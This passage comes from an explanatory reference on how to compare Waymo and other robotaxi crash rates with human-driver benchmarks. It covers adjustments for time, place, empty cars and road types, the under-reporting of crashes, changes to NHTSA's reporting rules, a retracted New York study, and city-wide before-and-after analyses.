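Neither of the main comparisons adjusts for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Chen and colleagues made a first attempt at this adjustment for San Francisco, using a 2016 estimate of traffic by time of day. Waymo drove 40% of its miles between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24% for all drivers. The adjustment raised the human benchmark by 5% for injury crashes and 16% for crashes with an airbag deployment.

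*Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, uses finer traffic data from Inrix, a company that tracks vehicle movements. The study covers 127 million driverless miles in the four counties containing Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human drivers were involved in crashes at 2 to 4.8 times the average rate on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends.

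According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), people do about 1.5% of their driving in those hours, compared with about 6% for Waymo. If the human crash rate in those hours is four times the average, a human benchmark adjusted to match Waymo's share would be about 14% higher than the ordinary one.

Adjusting for location, hour and day of the week together made the benchmark 1.41 to 1.71 times higher than the county average. This effect is larger than location or time usually has alone, but it already includes the location adjustment, so adding the two would count location twice. Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than the combined benchmark (77% to 88%). By this estimate it avoided 359 crashes, of which 189 would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

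Waymo's rate ratio of 0.18 is so far below 1 that modest errors in the benchmark change the conclusion very little. If the benchmark were 14% too low, the correct ratio would be about 0.16. If it were 20% too high, the ratio would be about 0.21. Unadjusted confounders would have to make the benchmark 5.6 times too high to bring the ratio to 1.

### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved a Waymo with nobody in it. Four fifths of those 31 caused only property damage, compared with just over half of the crashes in which someone was aboard the Waymo.

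*Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses reports from all operators of automated driving systems (ADS) to estimate how much empty cars affect the comparison of crash severity. Among the crashes it compares, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving a driverless car and 66% of those involving human drivers, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. When the driverless car had a passenger, someone was hurt in 44% of crashes, and the gap narrowed to about 22 points. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. This adjustment is imperfect because a car carrying a passenger may be on a different kind of street at a different hour from a car heading to its next pickup.

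If every driverless car had carried a passenger, injury crashes would have been roughly 1.56 times as common (44% ÷ 28%). Waymo's rate ratio for injury crashes would then be about 0.28, a reduction of 72% instead of 82%. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle, so most of the benefit can't be due to empty seats.

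Empty cars have no occupants to injure, which distorts the comparison of total injuries more than the comparison of injuries to bystanders. A pedestrian is no safer when the car that hits them is empty, so the pedestrian comparison needs no correction. However, empty miles expose bystanders to additional traffic without transporting anyone. Koopman told Zipper that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. If a private car would have made the same trip with no empty miles, the pedestrian rate ratio of 0.08 per mile becomes about 0.15 per trip.

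Waymo argues that its service could increase the total number of crashes only if it raised total driving by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. The arithmetic is wrong, and the correct threshold is higher. With a rate ratio of 0.18, a robotaxi that replaces one human-driven mile would have to drive 5.6 miles before it caused more injury crashes than the driver it replaced. But if it replaces a train ride or a walk, every mile adds some risk. A lower crash rate per mile therefore does not show that total harm in a city has fallen.

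### Road types and weather

Human drivers in the 50 largest US urban areas are in fatal crashes 2.3 times as often per mile on surface streets as on freeways, according to Waymo. A fleet that drove only on surface streets would look too dangerous in a comparison with all human driving, so both studies exclude freeways.

Even without them, Waymos and human drivers use different mixes of roads. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that Waymos have mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less, and that comparing them with ordinary human driving isn't fair. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were on streets with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. None were on roads with a limit above 45 mph, compared with 20% of human crashes.

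Liu's point is right for the most serious injuries, since a crash at 50 mph is much more likely to kill than one at 25. It is less clear for crashes in general, because slow streets in a dense city have more intersections, parked cars and pedestrians per mile. Nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit for these areas, so researchers can't calculate the effect. Reweighting by small cells partly accounts for it, because a downtown cell contains mostly slow streets.

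Weather probably has little effect on the comparison in these cities. Waymo stops its service when fog, rain or blowing sand exceeds certain thresholds, and no source gives human mileage for the same conditions. But only 4.9% of the human crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads, so removing all of them from the benchmark, without reducing its mileage, would lower it by only about 5%. Even that would overcorrect, because Waymo does drive on wet roads, where 2 of its 64 crashes happened. This argument would not hold in a city with long, snowy winters.

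The worst remaining problem may be differences within a single cell and hour. For example, a navigation system might choose a longer route to avoid a difficult left turn. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their adjustment can't remove these confounders.

A comparison that counts only crashes in which the car itself makes contact also misses some harm to bystanders, whether the car is automated or human-driven. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, and two people in it complained of back pain. Police data would not list a human-driven car in the Waymo's position either, so excluding such crashes is consistent. But if automated cars stop or hesitate in unexpected places more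 often than people do, the comparison will miss the crashes that other drivers have while avoiding those cars. Waymo would have excluded this crash anyway because it happened on a freeway.

### Which human drivers

Both studies compare the fleet with everyone who drives, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues defend this as a comparison with how people actually drive, and accept that a comparison with how well a person could drive is also legitimate. The comparison with actual driving is more useful to a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but it doesn't show which drivers the robotaxis replace.

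Someone who takes a Waymo home from a bar at 2 a.m. might otherwise have driven drunk or taken an Uber with a sober driver. The average driver at that hour is a poor comparison for the Uber driver, and adjusting for time of day makes this worse because drunk driving is part of what raises the benchmark at night. Suppose ride-hailing drivers crash 40% as often as the average driver on the same streets at the same hours, and two thirds of Waymo's miles replace theirs while the rest replace the average driver's. The benchmark should then be 0.6 times as high (⅔ × 0.4 + ⅓ × 1), which would raise a rate ratio of 0.18 to 0.30. The cars would still be much safer, but their crash rate would be 70% below the benchmark rather than 82%.

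Nobody can replace the assumed 40% with a good estimate yet. Waymo says that no public source gives crashes and mileage for taxis or ride-hailing across the range of outcomes it studies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used mileage from California's regulators to compare driverless cars in San Francisco with human Uber drivers. Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than the human drivers, while Cruise, the General Motors robotaxi company that has since closed, had significantly more. For crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, Cruise's rate did not differ dramatically from the human one. Because results varied this much between companies, Waymo's low crash rate can't be used to estimate the rates of other fleets.

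Robotaxi fleets are fairly new, so they can also be compared with newer human-driven cars, which have better brakes and automatic emergency braking. According to Waymo's summary, a study it conducted with the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims over 25 million driverless miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven cars. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Based on these rounded figures, the newer human-driven cars had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general. That difference is worth adjusting for, but it is small compared with the effect of the driver.

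Comparing the fleet with sober, attentive drivers would be more informative, but that requires knowing how many miles such people drive. Although police record whether a driver in a crash was drunk, nobody records the miles that drunk and sober people drive without crashing.

A driverless fleet's crash rate reflects both the cars and the remote workers who advise them in unusual situations. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, argues that safety claims should describe what those workers do. If a company cut the remote staff, the old rate might no longer apply.

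### Comparing crashes without mileage

Unlike the rate studies, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* can cover companies that keep their mileage private, because it compares only the mix of crash types. It compares 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, 576 of which involved a car with no driver on board, with a national sample of police-reported crashes.

For each type of crash, the comparison divides two shares:

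share ratio = (share of the automated cars' crashes that are of this type) ÷ (share of human drivers' crashes that are of this type)

Dividing a crash type's share of driverless-car crashes by its share of human drivers' crashes gives the rate ratio for that type divided by the rate ratio for all crashes. Mileage therefore cancels out, and so does any overall difference in safety. A fleet that had every type of crash ten times as often as human drivers would have the same mix of crashes as they do.

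A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the companies' written descriptions into the crash types that federal statistics use. Because automated fleets must report minor incidents that human drivers need not, the analysis used several definitions of a reportable crash and accepted a difference only if it held under all of them. Two differences met this test. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, usually a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of automated-fleet crashes as of human crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56.

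The finding on single-vehicle crashes looks solid, because the model labeled too many crashes as single-vehicle. The finding on turns is less certain, since the federal data offer no direct way to check the model's labels for turning crashes. Automated cars may handle left turns better than people do, or their routes may include fewer of them.

Other apparent differences disappeared on closer analysis. When any towed vehicle counted as a sign of a serious crash, serious collisions while reversing seemed about ten times as common among automated cars. But companies tow a car that can no longer drive itself, however slight the damage. In the full set of reports, only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle in 159. When the analysis counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained.

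### Who hits whom

Quasi-induced exposure goes a step further by estimating exposure from the crashes themselves. In a rear-end crash, one vehicle strikes and the other is struck. The method assumes that the struck vehicle did little to cause the crash, so that struck vehicles are close to a random sample of the traffic. If a group of drivers makes up 5% of the struck vehicles, it probably does about 5% of the driving. If it makes up 10% of the striking vehicles, its drivers run into others about twice as often as average. The estimate is therefore:

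striking ratio = times the group's vehicles strike ÷ times they are struck

In rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, a ratio of 0.121 (0.05 to 0.23). The ratio for all human drivers together is 1, since each rear-end crash between two of them has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. Excluding Waymo, which accounts for most of the data, the ratio for driverless cars was 0.143, with a wide interval of 0 to 0.45.

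The striking ratio can mislead if automated cars make other drivers more likely to hit them, for instance by braking abruptly. If a car struck others as often as a human driver does but was hit from behind eight times as often, its ratio would be 0.125, close to the one observed. Yet it would be no better at avoiding the car ahead and would be in far more crashes.

The mileage in the IIHS study allows a check on this for Waymo. Per mile, Waymo's cars struck the vehicle ahead 0.09 times as often as human drivers did, and were struck from behind 0.60 times as often (0.35 to 1.03). They were probably hit less often than human drivers, and certainly not eight times as often. Dividing 0.09 by 0.60 gives a striking ratio of 0.15, compared with the per-mile figure of 0.09, so the method that needs no mileage slightly overstated how often Waymo's cars ran into others relative to human drivers. Companies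 that keep their mileage private can't be checked this way.

The companies' written accounts can misrepresent who hit whom. In 26 crashes, the contact points on the vehicles showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle. The language model, given only the company's description, identified it as the striking vehicle in seven of them. The striking ratio therefore uses the coded contact points instead of the descriptions.

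A rear-end striking ratio measures harm to bystanders in the vehicle ahead but not to anyone on foot. Researchers could extend the idea to pedestrians by using the number of times a fleet's cars are struck from behind as a substitute for mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted 1 pedestrian crash and 13 rear-end strikes against Waymo's cars, while human drivers had about 1 pedestrian crash for every 5 times they were struck. By this measure, Waymo's pedestrian crash rate is 0.40 times that of human drivers, compared with 0.24 times when measured per mile. A single pedestrian crash is far too few for a real estimate, and the substitute would fail for a fleet that drives mostly where people walk. With more crashes, however, it would give at least a rough figure for companies that publish no mileage.

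## Unequal reporting of injuries

A robotaxi company usually learns of a collision at once from the car's sensors, and federal rules require it to report many collisions. A person who backs into a parked car may leave a note or drive away, and the police may never hear of it. Under-reporting, meaning known harm that never enters the record, is therefore probably much more common among human drivers. As in the hypothetical city at the start of this reference, the recorded rate ratio equals the true ratio times the share of the fleet's harms that are recorded, divided by the share of the benchmark's harms that are recorded.

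A fleet with more complete injury records than the benchmark looks more dangerous than it is, and one with less complete records looks safer. Researchers can also overcorrect for missing records. If they assume that the police miss half of all injury crashes when they really miss a quarter, they set the benchmark 50% too high and make the fleet look safer than it is.

### Crashes the police never record

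The usual US estimate of unreported crashes comes from *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023), an NHTSA report. About 32% of injury crashes in 2019 (1.0 million of 3.3 million) never reached police records, and neither did about 60% of crashes that only damaged property. Police records lacked 34% of minor injuries and 27% of moderate ones, but only 6% of serious ones and none at the next two severity levels.

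These figures depend on a telephone survey from late 2009 and early 2010 of people in roughly 2,300 households who had been in a crash during the previous 12 months. NHTSA reports that they had not told the police about 697 of 2,299 crashes, or about 30% after weighting. A similar survey in 1981 put the share at 47%. NHTSA paid for the newer survey, which is now 16 years old, partly because it worried that changes such as the spread of cell phones had made decades-old figures outdated.

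Blincoe and colleagues did not use the 30% directly. For property damage, insurers' records showed many more claims than the survey implied, so they used the insurance data and arrived at 60%. The figures also differ because officers don't always write a report when a driver calls. The damage threshold for a police report is $300 in Arizona, $1,000 in California and Texas, and $3,000 in Hawaii.

The survey had collected injury details only about the person on the phone, so the 2023 report multiplied the earlier estimate of unreported injuries by 1.51 to include other people in the same vehicle. Without this adjustment, the unreported share falls from 32% to about 24%. The report also uses 32% for both injured people and injury crashes, although the two shares need not be equal.

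### How much the correction changes Waymo's result

Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a benchmark of 3.77, which already includes the 32% correction. Without it, the benchmark is 3.77 × 0.68, or about 2.56, and the reduction is 74% instead of 82%. Other assumptions about human drivers give other figures:

| Human injury crashes missing from police records | Benchmark per million miles | Reduction with Waymo |
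|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 74% |
| 24% | 3.37 | 80% |
| 32% | 3.77 | 82% |
| 50% | 5.13 | 87% |

The first row assumes that the police missed no injury crashes, which is the worst case for Waymo as far as police records go. Even then, Waymo would have had to leave more than 500 injury crashes out of its reports, in addition to the 182 it reported, for its cars to be no safer than human drivers. Waymo concedes that under-reporting may differ between localities, so the national figure may not fit its cities, but the table suggests that this matters little for its result.

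The correction for underreporting, which relies on a 2010 phone survey, would matter a great deal for a fleet closer to the human average. A fleet with 2.8 injury crashes per million miles would look 9% more dangerous than human drivers without the correction and 26% safer with it.

One way around the problem is to compare only serious injuries, which the police rarely miss. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, about 3 against 58 expected, without correcting the benchmark. However, Waymo may undercount its own serious crashes, because it counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it and marks the crash as "unknown" if it can't get that report before publication. Even if five more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be about 86%.

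### What companies have to report

Before June 2025, NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO) covered any contact that caused any damage. Many of these events were trivial. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

The NHTSA reporting rules in force since June 16, 2025 cover only crashes in which the automated system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. A company must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to a hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle strikes a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist. It must report other crashes by the middle of the following month, but only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated car was the only vehicle involved, or the automated car struck another vehicle or object.

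NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that the agency wanted to filter out many crashes in which another driver ran into a stationary automated car. This suits the reporting order's purpose, which is to find defects. But the change should have reduced the number of reports in mid-2025 even if the cars drove exactly as before. Anyone who compared raw report counts from before and after the change would mistake its effect for an improvement in the software.

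The new thresholds may also have created a gap in the injury data. Suppose a driver rolls into the back of a stopped robotaxi, causes $600 of damage and complains of a sore neck. The order does not seem to require a report if nobody went to a hospital, no airbag deployed and no vehicle needed towing, because the damage is under $1,000 and the robotaxi struck nothing. However, Waymo says on its website that companies must report every crash with an alleged injury, and NHTSA's 2026 notice also describes injury crashes of this kind as still reportable.

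Waymo may still file the reports that the change made optional. If it doesn't, the missing reports have slightly lowered its measured injury rate, since it drove more than half of its miles after the change. The effect is probably small. If a quarter of all its injury crashes were missing from the reports, correcting for them would raise the rate ratio from 0.18 to 0.24.

The rule for people outside cars also changed. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) refers to the "involvement" of a vulnerable road user, whereas the current order refers to a "strike" by a vehicle. A cyclist who rides into the side of a stopped robotaxi and is bruised was involved in a crash, but on a literal reading no vehicle struck the cyclist. The change could affect many cases. Teoh and colleagues found 20 collisions with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists that a person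 might have reported to the police, and the automated car was the striking vehicle in only three. In the others, the road user ran into the car or other vehicles were involved.

Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to expand the order by collecting mileage by month and place, using the same injury scale as the police, and marking the most complete report of each crash. NHTSA received 14 comments in 2026 and left the order unchanged. It replied that the order is an early warning system for defects, not a way to make "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that collecting mileage would add to the burden. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would reopen the question of whether to make these changes.

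### Which crashes a person would have reported

Waymo raises the benchmark to correct for unequal reporting, whereas Teoh and colleagues count only the fleet crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. Their approach accounts for both the legal reporting threshold and people who ignore it, and it needs no national estimate of under-reporting, but it depends on judgment. The three researchers accepted an answer when two of them agreed, and discussed the rest.

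They judged 22% of the 736 crashes to be definitely or possibly reportable. The share was 83% for head-on crashes and 72% for side-on ones, but only 7% when a vehicle was reversing. It also rose with the automated car's speed, from 14% when the car was stopped to 55% at 45 mph or more. One would expect this pattern if the judgments were sensible.

The judgments that matter most for bystanders are the weakest. The team judged only 6 of the 39 crashes involving pedestrians (15%) reportable. Companies had to report even the lightest touch, so many of the other 33 were probably harmless. But people might well call the police after a car touches a pedestrian, even gently. The language model in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* followed a rule that counts any strike on a pedestrian or cyclist as reportable.

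The choice between these rules can reverse the result. Waymo's driverless cars had about half of the 736 crashes, so they may have had about 20 of the 39 that involved pedestrians. Counting all 20 instead of one would raise Teoh and colleagues' rate ratio for pedestrians from 0.24 to about 4.7. That figure would be badly wrong, because it would compare every contact a robotaxi recorded with only the police-reported collisions of human drivers.

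Teoh and colleagues checked their count against signs of police involvement and concluded that they had probably counted too many crashes. The percentages from that check don't quite support this, because they imply that police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 the team counted. If 180 is the better figure and Waymo's count rises in proportion, its overall reduction is 64% instead of 68%. However, police may be more likely to come when a crash involves a robotaxi, so the team's count could still be fair.

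### What the reports leave out

A company has to report only the crashes it has notice of, whether from its own sensors, a complaint or a news story. The order covers crashes in which an automated car contributed without touching anyone, for example by braking so that two other cars collided. But the car's impact sensors may not register a collision two cars back, and the people in it may not know that a robotaxi caused it. NHTSA does not collect near misses. Waymo's comparison also leaves out the no-contact crashes that are reported.

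Companies also write the narratives and can ask NHTSA to keep them confidential. Nearly all of those that Teoh and colleagues read had passages blacked out, and some were blacked out entirely. Even full narratives can omit basic facts. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compared narratives with the coded fields in the same reports. Among 241 crashes with a coded injury, a model using only the narratives classified 18 as not reportable because the narrative never mentioned the injury. The same happened in 20 of 112 crashes with a coded airbag deployment. A researcher who relied on the narratives alone would therefore undercount serious crashes and overstate the fleet's safety.

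The best-known incomplete report came from Cruise. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and dragged her, probably injuring her further. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road that month, and in 2024 it signed a consent order with NHTSA for failing to report the crash fully.

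Leaving out the dragging would not have changed a count of crashes, since the collision is one pedestrian crash either way. But it hid the harm that the robotaxi itself had added. A reader of the shorter account would conclude that another driver had caused the collision and that the robotaxi could have done little about it. The full account shows that the robotaxi moved off with a person underneath it, which is a defect that could recur.

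A company that withholds information risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series. NHTSA also looks through police reports, news stories and complaints for crashes that companies should have reported. But it decided in 2026 not to require independent verification, because checking each report first would delay the warning. That is reasonable for an agency that can investigate afterwards, but a researcher who has only the published data has to rely mostly on what the company reported for the fleet's side of the comparison.

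### The retracted New York comparison

Unequal records can also make a fleet look worse than it is. In July 2026 a transportation research program at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans compared Waymo's cars nationwide with New York City's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts, whose drivers robotaxis would probably replace. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* reports that Waymo had about 67% fewer injury crashes per mile than the city's for-hire fleet, but its rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was 1.5 times as high.

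Nessen (2026) reported in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* that the second figure came from 3 serious crashes for Waymo and 16 for the for-hire fleet. Waymo questioned how the researchers had decided which injuries were serious. The researchers later retracted the safety analysis, citing discrepancies between city agencies in their data on serious for-hire crashes and their definitions of such crashes.

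The published results already gave reason to suspect unequal reporting. If Waymo's rate of injury crashes was a third of the for-hire rate but its rate of serious ones was 1.5 times as high, then an injury crash was about 4.5 times as likely to be serious when it involved a Waymo. Waymo's crashes could have been that much worse, but the same pattern would appear if the city's data left out most of the serious for-hire crashes. For example, if the data included only a third of the for-hire crashes that would have counted as serious for Waymo, the true rate ratio would be 0.5 instead of 1.5. The retraction notice does not give the direction of the error, so the correct ratio could be above or below 1.

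Even with perfect records, the comparison would have been inconclusive. The ratio of 1.5 is based on 3 crashes and 16, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 5. If one of Waymo's three crashes had been just below the threshold for "serious", the ratio would have been 1.0. Open Plans acknowledged at the time that Waymo's limited mileage made firm conclusions difficult. It also compared cars in Phoenix and Los Angeles with drivers in New York, so differences between the cities would have confounded the comparison even with many more crashes.

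### Insurance and hospital records

Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports or the company's account, because the person seeking compensation files the claim. Claims for Waymo and for human drivers therefore come from the same process. A study covering 3.8 million miles found no injury claims for Waymo and 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers. The later Swiss Re study found 92% fewer injury claims. Neither study needs the 32% correction, and both found differences in the same direction as the crash reports.

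Injury claims can overstate a fleet's harm if people are quicker to claim against a large company whose cars film everything, and understate it if the company quietly settles small cases itself. Liability claims also mostly concern crashes blamed on the insured driver, so robotaxis hit from behind at red lights should generate few. That probably explains part of the difference between the 92% reduction in injury claims and the 82% reduction in injury crashes.

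Researchers can also match two sets of records, such as police and insurance files, and use the overlap to estimate what both missed, as they can with two observers' counts of carcasses. The survey behind the US estimates makes it possible to see how far such an estimate can fall short, because it asked drivers about both the police and their insurers. Among vehicles damaged in crashes that did not injure their occupants, the answers were:

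| | Reported to police | Not reported to police |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to insurer | 58.4% | 20.4% |
| Not reported to insurer | 5.8% | 15.3% |

A researcher with only the police and insurer files would not see the 15.3% of cases reported to neither. The overlap method would estimate that share as 20.4% (insurer only) × 5.8% (police only) ÷ 58.4% (both), or about 2%, and conclude that the police had missed 26% of cases. By the drivers' own accounts, the police had missed 36%. People who don't call the police often don't call their insurer either, so the overlap method gives a minimum for the number of missing cases.

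Matching police files with hospital records should have the same weakness, because an ambulance call often brings the police too, while a pedestrian with a bruised hip may go to neither the police nor a hospital. Hospital records would still add people who walk away from a collision and seek treatment the next day. The earlier work behind the 32% estimate already used injury data from the Consumer Product Safety Commission as well as the phone survey. However, hospital files seldom show whether a person or a computer was driving, so on their own they can improve the benchmark but not the fleet's count.

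The pedestrian benchmark needs this most, because the 32% covers all injury crashes and the survey adjusted only for other injured people in the same vehicle. Blincoe and colleagues' tables allow a rough estimate. Of the people police recorded as injured outside a car, apparently including motorcyclists, 30% had a moderate or worse injury, about twice the share for all injured people. If police missed injuries outside cars as often as other injuries of the same severity, they missed about 30% of them. The true figure could be higher, because a pedestrian has no damaged car to claim for and the driver may have fled.

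The size of the correction for missing police records can't reverse Waymo's result for pedestrians. Without any correction, the number of pedestrian injury crashes expected from human drivers would fall from 93 to about 63, and Waymo's reduction in these crashes would be 89% instead of 93%.

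## City-wide comparisons before and after a rollout

A crash rate per mile shows how dangerous a fleet's driving is, but the number of people hurt in a city also depends on how much everyone drives and how they behave around the new cars. In an area-level study, researchers count every injury in a city before and after a fleet arrives, whether or not the fleet was involved, and compare the change with the change in cities without one. This is a before-after-control-impact (BACI) study with cities in place of stretches of road, so it also assumes parallel trends.

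### What a rate per mile leaves out

Part of the extra driving is the empty miles between passengers. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, analyzed 86 million miles that Waymo drove in California between August 2023 and December 2025 and found that about 54% had a passenger on board. The share rose from 36% in the first month but has stayed at 55% to 57% since mid-2025. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that human ride-hailing drivers also cover more than 40% of their miles without a passenger, so a robotaxi that replaces an Uber may add much less traffic than one that replaces a private car.

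Robotaxis can also replace bus rides and walks, or prompt trips that people would not otherwise have made, which is why Koopman told Zipper that deaths per person are a better measure than deaths per mile. Ride-hailing gives some reason to worry, since it caused about half of the growth in San Francisco's congestion between 2010 and 2016, according to the county transportation authority's *Congestion Management Program 2025* (SFCTA, 2025).

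A rollout may also change how other people behave. Pedestrians who learn that robotaxis always stop may step out more boldly, including in front of human drivers. A driver stuck behind a robotaxi that keeps to the speed limit has to slow down, which probably prevents some injuries. The fleet's own crash rate includes neither effect.

Autonomous vehicles can harm people without touching them. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, many Waymos froze and blocked major intersections. If a patient dies because a blocked ambulance arrived too late, no crash database will include the death. The head of the San Francisco Bicycle Coalition complains that Waymos routinely stop in bike lanes. If a cyclist swerves around one and another car hits the cyclist, the city's injury total includes the crash, but Waymo's own comparison does not.

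### San Francisco's injury count

In April 2026, Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* used city totals to argue that robotaxis had not made streets safer. It reported that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose by 2.6%, from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and that deaths rose from 26 to 27. An increase of 11 injuries is 0.4%, not 2.6%. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* repeated the wrong percentage and reported a fall in deaths instead of a rise, though it added that the numbers weren't Waymo's fault.

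The 2023 baseline is also wrong, because driverless cars were already in San Francisco that year. Streetsblog NYC dated Waymo's start there to June 2024, when the company opened its service to everyone. But *First million rider-only miles* (Waymo, 2023) describes driverless cars in the densest parts of the city by January 2023, and paid service began that August. By the end of March 2024, Waymo's cars had driven more than 3.8 million miles in the city with nobody at the wheel (Waymo, 2024). Cruise's cars were also there for most of 2023. A comparison of 2023 with 2025 can therefore at best measure the growth of the fleet, not its arrival.

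The result also depends on the year chosen. San Francisco had 42 fatal collisions in 2024, tied with 2022 for the most since 2011. That count includes freeways, so it doesn't match the 26 and 27 exactly. Still, someone comparing 2024 with 2025 would probably have found a large fall in deaths and could have credited it to Waymo.

The larger problem is that the comparison has no control city, and much else changed in San Francisco over those two years. SFCTA's midweek traffic counts rose by about 4%, which alone would have added about 116 injuries if injuries rise in proportion to traffic. Its single-day counts of cyclists rose by 42% in the morning peak and 36% in the evening peak, so more people were at risk of being hit. In July 2025 the city passed a street safety law that promotes speed cameras and redesigned streets.

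Streetsblog NYC's second example is Phoenix, where Waymo has operated since 2020 and pedestrian deaths rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023. Chance would rarely produce a rise that large, but Waymo's fleet was too small to have caused 29 more deaths or to have prevented that many. Its driverless cars passed one million miles in January 2023, in all cities combined, and American drivers cover about 80 million miles for every death.

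### Dilution

Suppose a fleet takes over a share *s* of a city's driving and has a rate ratio of *r*. The remaining share, 1 − *s*, is as dangerous as before, and the fleet's share is *r* times as dangerous. The new total is (1 − *s*) + *s* × *r* times the old one, so:

change in the city's total = *s* × (*r* − 1)

If a fleet drives 2% of the miles and has a rate ratio of 0.2 (one-fifth the injuries per mile), the total falls by 1.6%, which is 46 of San Francisco's 2,896 injuries. Even if nothing else changed, the difference between two years would vary by chance. If injuries follow a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation of that difference is √(2,896 + 2,907), or about 76, so the difference could be up to about 150 in either direction. The true range is wider because one crash can injure several people. The fleet's effect can therefore be too diluted to detect in the city's total.

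The formula assumes that each robotaxi mile replaces one human-driven mile. If it replaces only *d* of a mile, and the fleet's mileage is a share *f* of what people drove before, the change is *f* × (*r* − *d*), so the fleet reduces harm only if *d* is greater than *r*.

Waymo's share of driving in San Francisco is close to 2%. Caltrans, the state transport department, estimates that people drove 7.02 million miles a day in the county in 2024, or about 2.56 billion in the year. Waymo had driven 82.4 million driverless miles in the Bay Area by June 2026, up from the 29.9 million that EVMagz reported for June 2025. The increase of about 52.5 million miles is 2.05% of the county's annual driving. Some of those miles were outside the county, so the true share is lower, and the fleet was smaller in 2025. SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* notes that Waymo stopped disclosing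 local trip numbers in 2025, so a more exact figure isn't public.

However, a 2% share of miles can mean a larger share of injuries. Nearly half of the county's driving is on state highways, largely freeways, and the fleet's share on the city's own streets could be as high as 4.4%. Robotaxis also work in the more dangerous districts. And because a two-car crash involves two cars, a fleet with 4% of the traffic would be in nearly 8% of such crashes if it drove like everyone else. The *s* in the formula should be the share of the city's injury crashes that the fleet's miles would otherwise have produced.

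A second estimate, based on Waymo's own rates, already includes these effects. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is 0.67 per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 6.71, which implies 317 fewer injury crashes over 52.5 million miles. Police records would have included about 215 of those.

| Assumption | Change in San Francisco's yearly total |
|---|---|
| 2% of miles, rate ratio 0.2, each mile replaces a human-driven mile | 46 fewer |
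| Same, but only miles with a passenger (54%) replace human driving | 20 fewer |
| Same, but every trip replaces a walk or a bus ride | 12 more |
| Waymo's San Francisco rates, each mile replaces a human-driven mile | about 215 fewer |
| Same, but only miles with a passenger replace human driving | about 105 fewer |

The last two rows count crashes rather than injured people, and they assume that Waymo's benchmark is correct. They suggest that the fleet may be getting large enough to affect a city total noticeably. But the 2025 count isn't enough to distinguish between the rows. The recorded rise of 11 injuries could have occurred because traffic growth added 116 and the fleet prevented 105, and it would be just as unremarkable if neither had happened.

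### Rollouts at different times

Data from many cities can separate a fleet's effect from local events, because a wet winter or a new speed camera program rarely arrives everywhere on the same day as the robotaxis. Economists call a BACI comparison "difference-in-differences", and the version in which places adopt something at different times is staggered. The usual regression gives every city its own base level and every month its own shift, and then estimates one effect:

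log(expected injuries) = city term + month term + *d* × (1 if a fleet operates there, otherwise 0)

*Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2021) showed that *d* is a weighted average of many two-city comparisons, some of which use cities that already have the system as controls. Researchers had long assumed that *d* was the average effect. Using those cities as controls can distort *d* when the effect changes over time. In a simple example, two cities each have 100 injuries a year, and a fleet prevents 5 in its first year and 10 in its second because it grows.

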